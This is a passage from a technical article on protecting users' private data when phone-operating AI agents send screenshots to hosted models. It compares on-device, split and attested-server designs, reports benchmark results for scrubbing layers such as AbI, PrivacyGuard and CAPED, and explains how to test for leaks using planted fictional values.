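Noise doesn't remove the information. A recipient who knows about the method could train a model on altered screenshots or filter out the noise first, and the researchers didn't test this. A company that keeps a screenshot for 18 months can also try it again with every new model released in that time, and the phone can't add more noise to a picture it has already sent. A solid box over Dana's card number doesn't have this weakness because it removes the digits from the image.

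### Keep the screen on the phone and send only a plan

Some agents avoid uploading the screen by having a hosted model plan the task while the device reads the screen. In EcoAgent (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a hosted model breaks the task into steps, and smaller models on the device carry them out and check the results. The device reports back in short text descriptions instead of screenshots. MMPro (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also separates perception, planning and execution, and Cen and colleagues group it with systems that work on structured descriptions of the interface rather than pixels.

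Sending the hosted model a local model's text descriptions instead of a screenshot keeps faces, thumbnails and recommendations out of the upload unless the local model describes them. The descriptions can still reveal private information. For example, "A banner from Tom about a clinic is covering the search field" is accurate and useful, but it gives the provider everything that matters about Tom's message. The phone therefore needs to scrub the descriptions as it would any other text. The hosted model also depends on what the local model notices. If the local model misreads the recipient's name, the hosted model has no picture to check it against.

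A developer can also divide the work by app. A small local model could handle banking, health and messaging apps, even if it failed more often, and a hosted model could handle maps and music.

### Run the whole agent locally

An agent that runs entirely on the phone sends nothing to a model provider, and such agents have improved quickly. In 2025, Fan and colleagues ran the whole agent on local, general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It completed 10% to 33% of DroidTask, while GPT-4o completed 74%. GUI-Owl-7B, a model of about the same size trained to operate interfaces, completes 66.4% of AndroidWorld tasks. The benchmarks differ, so the two results don't measure the improvement exactly, but small models can now complete many phone tasks.

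GUI-Owl-7B also served as the remote agent in CAPED's test. Fan and colleagues fitted a compressed 7-billion-parameter language model into 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a phone with 16. A developer should check whether uploading to a model of that size is necessary before building an elaborate layer to protect the uploads. Getting GUI-Owl onto a phone would still take considerable work, because it has to process images as well as text and its published instructions assume server hardware.

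The best agents on AndroidWorld remain well ahead of local models, scoring up to 84.5% in Cen and colleagues' comparison. The gap is probably wider in commercial apps, where even the strongest hosted models often fail. A local model also drains the battery and takes memory from other apps. Apps still send data to their own servers, so the payment company will know about a dinner payment whether the model is local or hosted.

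In much of this research, "local" means a desktop computer. Fan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a desktop graphics card, Cen and colleagues used a workstation, and parts of CAPED ran on a separate service. MaskClaw's definition of a trusted environment includes a company's private server. This can be sensible for someone who owns the machine, since screens would leave the phone but stay under the user's or the employer's control, but an employer's server is a poor place for an employee's medical messages.

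### Servers that outsiders can check

If a task needs a model that only a data center can run, the remaining option is to limit what the data center can do with the screen. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests its on-device models cannot handle. Apple publishes the software that runs on these servers and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each release in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone obtains a signed statement of which software a server is running and encrypts the request so that only servers with a fingerprint in the log can read it. Apple says that the servers delete the data after answering and that its staff cannot see requests in progress.

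This is a stronger assurance than a promise like ByteDance's about the Doubao phone, because security researchers can examine the published software, and a phone should refuse to send data to a server that runs any other software.

The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of errors, so the protection depends on competent review of each release. It also depends on the security of the chip that signs the statement. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a cheap device on the memory connection to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features, which let them forge the signed statements. Apple uses its own chips, and the researchers didn't show that the attack works on them, but developers who rent protected servers elsewhere often rely on Intel or AMD.

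The guarantee covers only requests sent to these servers. If an assistant passes the screen to another company's model, that company's terms apply. These servers also receive everything on the screen that the phone doesn't remove first, so Tom's message would still leave the phone.

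## Test the whole arrangement before relying on it

A scrubbing layer can fail by letting personal data through, or by hiding so much that the agent stops working. Testing the detector and the placeholders separately can't rule out either failure, because the parts affect each other. If the detector misses Dana's name in the instruction but hides it on the payment screen, the agent searches for a name that is no longer there. A developer has to run complete tasks with every part switched on, then check whether the agent finished and what it uploaded.

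### Tasks completed with and without protection

Wen and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with AutoDroid, using GPT-4 and five apps, including contacts, text messages and the calendar. Their privacy filter lowered the share of correct actions from 92.9% to 89.9% and the share of completed tasks from 75.4% to 69.9%. A task counted as completed only if every action matched a recorded solution, so reaching the goal by another route counted as a failure.

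Later studies let the agent operate running apps. AndroidLab has 138 tasks in nine apps, and AndroidWorld has 116 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with a 95% interval for the change where one is available. If the interval includes zero, the test can't show whether the layer helped or hurt.

| Layer and test | Agent's model | Without layer | With layer | Change in points (95% interval) |
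|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid's filter, five apps | GPT-4 | 75.4% | 69.9% | −5.5 |
| AbI, AndroidLab with screenshots | GPT-4o | 44.2% | 40.6% | −3.6 |
| AbI, AndroidLab with screenshots | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 63.8% | −6.5 |
| AbI, AndroidLab with text only | GPT-4o | 35.5% | 41.3% | +5.8 |
| AbI, AndroidLab with text only | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 54.3% | −3.6 |
| PrivacyGuard, AndroidLab | Gemini 3 Flash | 60.9% | 63.0% | +2.2 (−3.6 to +8.0) |
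| PrivacyGuard, AndroidLab | Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.8% | 56.5% | +0.7 (−5.8 to +7.3) |
| PrivacyGuard, AndroidLab | Qwen3.7-Max | 58.7% | 55.8% | −2.9 (−9.4 to +3.6) |
| PrivacyGuard, AndroidLab | GPT-4o | 45.7% | 42.0% | −3.6 (−10.1 to +2.9) |
| CAPED, AndroidWorld | GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 55.2% | −11.2 (−19.4 to −3.0) |

The AbI rows come from the April 2026 revision of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, who give no intervals. The interval for CAPED was calculated from the published task counts.

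Yuan and Li found no clear loss in task success with PrivacyGuard. Across the four models, the protected agent succeeded at 38 tasks that the unprotected agent failed, and failed 43 that the unprotected agent completed. The other 471 of the 552 pairs had the same outcome with and without protection. Language models vary from run to run, so some outcomes would have changed even without the added layer. The intervals allow for the choice of tasks but not for this variation, so the real uncertainty is larger.

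The number of tasks a developer needs depends on how often the outcome changes. If q is the share of tasks that end differently in the two runs, and d is the fall the developer wants to detect, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it at 95% confidence needs about

n = 7.85 × (q − d²) / d²

tasks. In Yuan and Li's runs, q was about 0.15, so detecting a fall of five percentage points would take about 460 tasks. AndroidLab's 138 tasks are enough only for a fall of about nine points.

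CAPED's loss on AndroidWorld is harder to explain by chance. The protected agent failed 19 tasks that the unprotected agent completed, and completed 6 that the unprotected agent failed. If the layer made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time.

Shen and colleagues found that six of the 19 new failures were mainly due to the test environment or the state of an app. In another six, the agent succeeded when the researchers reran the task under diagnostic conditions. They attributed the remaining seven to CAPED. In these, the altered screen usually led the agent down a different path, and it ran out of steps before it could recover. CAPED rarely covered a button or label that the agent needed. The researchers rightly left the official score unchanged, because the unprotected agent probably failed some tasks through bad luck too.

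Results from different studies aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. Without protection, Gemini 3 Flash completed 70.3% of AndroidLab tasks in Zhao and colleagues' test but 60.9% in Yuan and Li's. That gap is larger than the effect of AbI or PrivacyGuard on any model. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since Zhao and colleagues had a vision model judge from screenshots whether the agent had finished the task.

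Comparisons within one study are more informative. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that replaced every value with the same label, "[privacy information]". With Gemini 3 Flash and screenshots, this version completed 55.8% of the tasks, eight points less than the version with AbI's typed codes. Yuan and Li compared PrivacyGuard directly with AbI and found a clear difference only with Gemini 3 Flash, where PrivacyGuard's completion rate was 5.8 points higher (interval 0.7 to 10.9).

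### Why an average can hide a broken layer

Most benchmark tasks don't need a protected value. Suppose 10 tasks in a set of 100 do, and the unprotected agent completes 60% of those 10 and 60% of the other 90. A layer that made all 10 impossible without affecting the rest would lower the overall success rate from 60% to 54%. That drop could easily go unnoticed on a benchmark the size of AndroidLab, but someone who uses an agent mainly to pay people and send messages would find the layer useless.

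AndroidLab contains little personal data. AbI marked 3.5% of the text in its instructions, 4.4% of the content in its screenshots and 0.4% of its accessibility trees. Yuan and Li also ran a version of PrivacyGuard that erased values without leaving references in their place. Of the 138 tasks, it completed 83 with Gemini 3 Flash and 69 with Qwen3.7-Plus, which were one and eight fewer than the unprotected agent completed with the same models.

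The ten WeChat tasks that Yuan and Li designed to require a hidden value are a much harder test. An agent that sees only erased values scores zero on them by definition. PrivacyGuard completed 37 of its 60 runs, against 15 for codes that match only exact values. When the layer issued new references on every screen, the agents completed one run of 60. PrivacyGuard's results also depended on which value the task required:

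| Required value | Qwen, successes in 6 runs | Gemini, successes in 6 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 6 | 4 |
| Full address | 5 | 4 |
| City | 3 | 5 |
| District | 1 | 2 |
| Apartment details | 2 | 5 |

With six runs in each cell, only the broad pattern is informative. Yuan and Li didn't run these tasks without protection, so some of the failures may be due to the tasks rather than the references. A developer who copies the design should add unprotected runs and separately report tasks that need a hidden value.

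### How hidden content changes the model's plans

Running whole tasks is slow, and when one fails, it may not be clear which screen caused the problem. In GUIGuard-Bench, Wang and colleagues replay recorded tasks instead. At each step, a model sees the recorded screenshot and writes a plan for the next action. It then sees the next recorded screenshot, regardless of its plan. Each model goes through the recording once with the original screenshots and once with private regions hidden.

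GPT-5 then compares the two plans for each step. It scores them 0 if they describe different goals or actions and 4 if the action, target and intent are the same. Wang and colleagues consider an average of 3 acceptable.

| Model | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.98 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 2.51 | 0.85 |
| Fara-7B | 1.21 | 0.92 |
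| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The large general models did best, and two of the three small models trained to operate interfaces did very poorly, so a developer who tests a layer with one model can't assume it will work with another. GPT-5's scores seem reasonable, since people rated 587 of the plan pairs and their ratings matched its scores exactly in 67% of cases and came within one point in 97%. But a model that planned twice from the same original screenshot would also make some different choices, so a score of 4 isn't a realistic target.

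Of the four ways of hiding content, random blocks kept the plans most similar (2.11 on average), ahead of pixelation (2.06), black boxes (1.97) and invented replacement text (1.79). Random blocks may have done well partly because they leave some of the original visible. Replacement text may have scored low because of how the plans were compared. If one plan is to tap Dana and the other is to tap an invented name in the same place, GPT-5 may count these as different targets, although a layer that restores names would change the invented name back to Dana.

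Hiding content also makes it harder for models to tap the right place. Wang and colleagues asked models to locate a described target on 970 Android screenshots, each with at least two private items. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the target 97.9% of the time on the original screenshots and 77.5% when black boxes covered the private items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96.5% to 70.6%. Screens with less private content should cause fewer errors.

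Wang and colleagues also tested the approach with live apps, on the MobileWorld benchmark. A local model found the private content, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned the actions, and another model carried them out. Hiding only high-risk information caused a fairly small loss in performance, but also hiding medium- and low-risk information caused a large one.

In another setting, the layer hid private information only if the task didn't need it. The agent did better than when the layer hid all high- and medium-risk information, even though the layer hid about twice as much in total (25.5% against 11.9%). It still did much worse than the unprotected agent. In a similar experiment on AndroidWorld, the researchers attributed much of the remaining gap to the detector, which left some private content visible and covered some content that the agent needed.

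### Delay

Every screenshot has to pass through the layer before upload, so even a short delay adds up over a task. The last column assumes a task with 25 screenshots.

| Layer | Where researchers measured it | Added per screenshot | Added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbI | Computer with a powerful graphics card | 1.77 seconds | 44 seconds |
| PrivacyGuard | Xiaomi 12S, a phone from 2022 | 1.38 seconds | 34 seconds |
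| CAPED | Test computer and a separate service | 2.33 seconds | 64 seconds |

CAPED's total includes 5.7 seconds at the start of each task, when a local model works out what the task needs. The rest of CAPED's work takes just over a fifth of the 10.8 seconds in a complete step.

On the Xiaomi phone, OCR took 1.14 of the 1.38 seconds, and PrivacyGuard needed only 0.04 seconds to find the personal data in the resulting text. In AbI, OCR accounted for less than half of the delay. Most of CAPED's delay comes from finding the text and other elements on the screen. A developer could save time by processing only the parts of the screen that have changed since the last upload, or by taking text from the accessibility tree where it is complete.

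Restoring a value on the phone took about 0.02 seconds on average, which a user wouldn't notice. Memory may be a bigger problem on cheap phones, because PrivacyGuard used almost a gigabyte while working. None of the 16 test runs on the Xiaomi crashed, and the agent completed 14 of the tasks. Yuan and Li give no figures for battery use or heat, so a team should run several long tasks in a row on the slowest phone it supports.

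### Plant fictional values in real apps

A team can measure leaks reliably only if it knows every private fact on the test phone. The phone should have the apps that the agent's users have, signed in to accounts that the team created for the test. The choice of apps can change the result. On Shen and colleagues' 28 tasks with planted facts, the agent completed one more task with CAPED than without it. On AndroidWorld, where many steps took place on screens that CAPED's rules didn't recognise, the agent completed 13 fewer tasks with CAPED.

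Each planted value should be unique, so that a match in an upload shows where it came from. The values should include difficult cases, such as a contact called Grant, a name in Chinese characters, a phone number without an area code and an address that runs over three lines. North America's numbering plan reserves 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, so an agent that dials one by mistake won't reach a stranger. A cancelled virtual card is better than the usual test card numbers, which some detectors skip, because its number passes the Luhn check and no shop can charge it.

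Before running anything, the team should write down what counts as a leak for each item. Shen and colleagues left facts that the task needed out of their leakage rate. A layer with placeholders should meet a stricter standard, because the agent can often use a value without the provider seeing it. For the payment to Dana, the list might look like this:

| Planted item | What the agent needs | What counts as a leak |
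|---|---|---|
| Amount, 48.20 | The readable value | Nothing |
| Dana's name | A placeholder | Her first name or surname |
| Dana's phone number and address | Nothing, once it has found her | Enough digits or words to narrow down who or where she is |
| Dana's photo | Nothing | A visible face |
| Card number | At most a placeholder | Any digits beyond the last four |
| Tom's message | Nothing | The clinic appointment, even without Tom's name |

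The team should run every task several times both with and without the layer. The repeated unprotected runs show how much the results vary by chance and provide original uploads for checking the next stage of the test.

### Give every upload to a strong model

The safest place to collect the uploads is in the agent's own code, just before encryption. The team should save the entire request, including the instruction, the screenshot, any accessibility tree and the history of earlier steps. An ordinary text search for the planted values, in all their common formats, will find many leaks in the text parts of the request.

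For the pictures, the team needs a model that tries to recover the values. Because all the values are fictional, the test can use a hosted model, unlike the scrubbing layer, and the team should choose the strongest one available. The team should give the model each upload separately, then all the uploads from a task in order. It should ask the model to list everything private, then ask direct questions, such as what phone number belongs to NAME_1. If the layer calculates its codes from the real values, as AbI does, the team should also write a program that tries possible values until the codes match.

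The model that reads the uploads needs testing too. The models that Yuan and Li used as readers recovered 98% of the private values from the original PrivScreen screenshots, so when they failed on a protected screenshot, the value was probably unreadable. A reader that recovered only 70% from the originals would make any protection layer look more effective than it is. The team should also include uploads from tasks in which a value such as "New York" never appeared, to check whether the reader outputs it anyway by guessing.

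Wang and colleagues gave two models screenshots in which black boxes covered every private region that people had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recovered 6.6% of the private items, and a large Qwen model recovered 1.9%. Nobody can read through a black box, so these items came from places the people had missed. Planted values reduce this problem, although a planted value may also appear on a screen where nobody expects it. Because one model recovered more items than the other, the team should test with at least two and count a value as leaked if any of them recovers it.

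To compare layers fairly, the team should count leaks only in tasks that the agent completed with every layer. It should count leaks in failed tasks separately, because a user whose payment fails has still uploaded the screens.

The results also need to be broken down by data type and language, because a single overall figure can hide a weakness in one type or language. On PrivScreen, readers recovered about 8% of all values from PrivacyGuard's finished screenshots. They recovered no phone numbers or email addresses, but 16% to 17% of people's names. In Yuan and Li's test with English and Chinese chats, the share of values that AbI leaked was about twice as high in Chinese as in English.

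### Search the logs and crash reports

Real values can also leave the phone by routes that don't involve the model. A programmer looking for a bug may have the app write each screen's text to a log before the layer processes it. Many developers receive automatic crash reports through an outside company, which can contain whatever the app was working on. An agent may also keep its own notes. Zhao and colleagues point out that AppCopilot, another phone agent, stores information about the user for future tasks.

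After the test runs, the team should search for the planted values in:

- the phone's system log and the files that the agent has saved, including copies of screenshots
- logs on the developer's own servers
- reports sent to crash and analytics services
- records kept by any router between the agent and the model provider

Apart from the apps themselves, only the layer's mapping table should contain the real values. The team should also confirm that any test mode that saves this table, such as PrivacyGuard's, is switched off in the released version.

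The team should then make the layer fail on purpose. It can stop the OCR program while the payment screen is open, or fill the phone's memory until Android closes the detector. The agent should stop and upload nothing. If it sends the original screenshot instead, the layer will leak personal data whenever the phone is short of memory, even if it passed every other test.

### How much a clean result proves

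Suppose a team finds no leaks in n independent trials, where a trial is one run of a task with planted values. If the true chance of a leak in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, the rule of thumb for testing a detector. If a team sees no leaks in 300 runs, p is 0.0099, so the team can claim only that the true rate is probably below about 1%. At that rate, someone who gives the agent one task a day would have three or four leaks a year. The table gives the highest plausible leak rate for tests of different sizes.

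| Leaks found | 100 trials | 300 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

These figures apply only if the trials are independent, and 300 runs of the same payment to Dana are nearly the same trial repeated. A team might instead run 60 different tasks five times each. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 100, independent ones. A clean result would then be consistent with a leak rate of up to 3%.

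The team also needs enough trials for each language it supports, since 300 clean runs in English provide little evidence about Chinese. Four languages would take 1,200 runs. Shen and colleagues' AndroidWorld run averaged about 12 steps per task and 10.8 seconds per step. At that speed, 1,200 runs would take about 44 hours on one phone. Testing several data types needn't require more runs, because one task can contain a name, a phone number and an address, and the team can count each type separately.

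A clean result applies only to the versions the team tested. An update to a payment app can move the recipient's address to a new place, and a new agent model may go through screens that the old one never opened. The team should repeat the test after such changes. It should also keep the test uploads and give them to stronger models as they appear, because a provider that has stored a user's screenshots can do the same.
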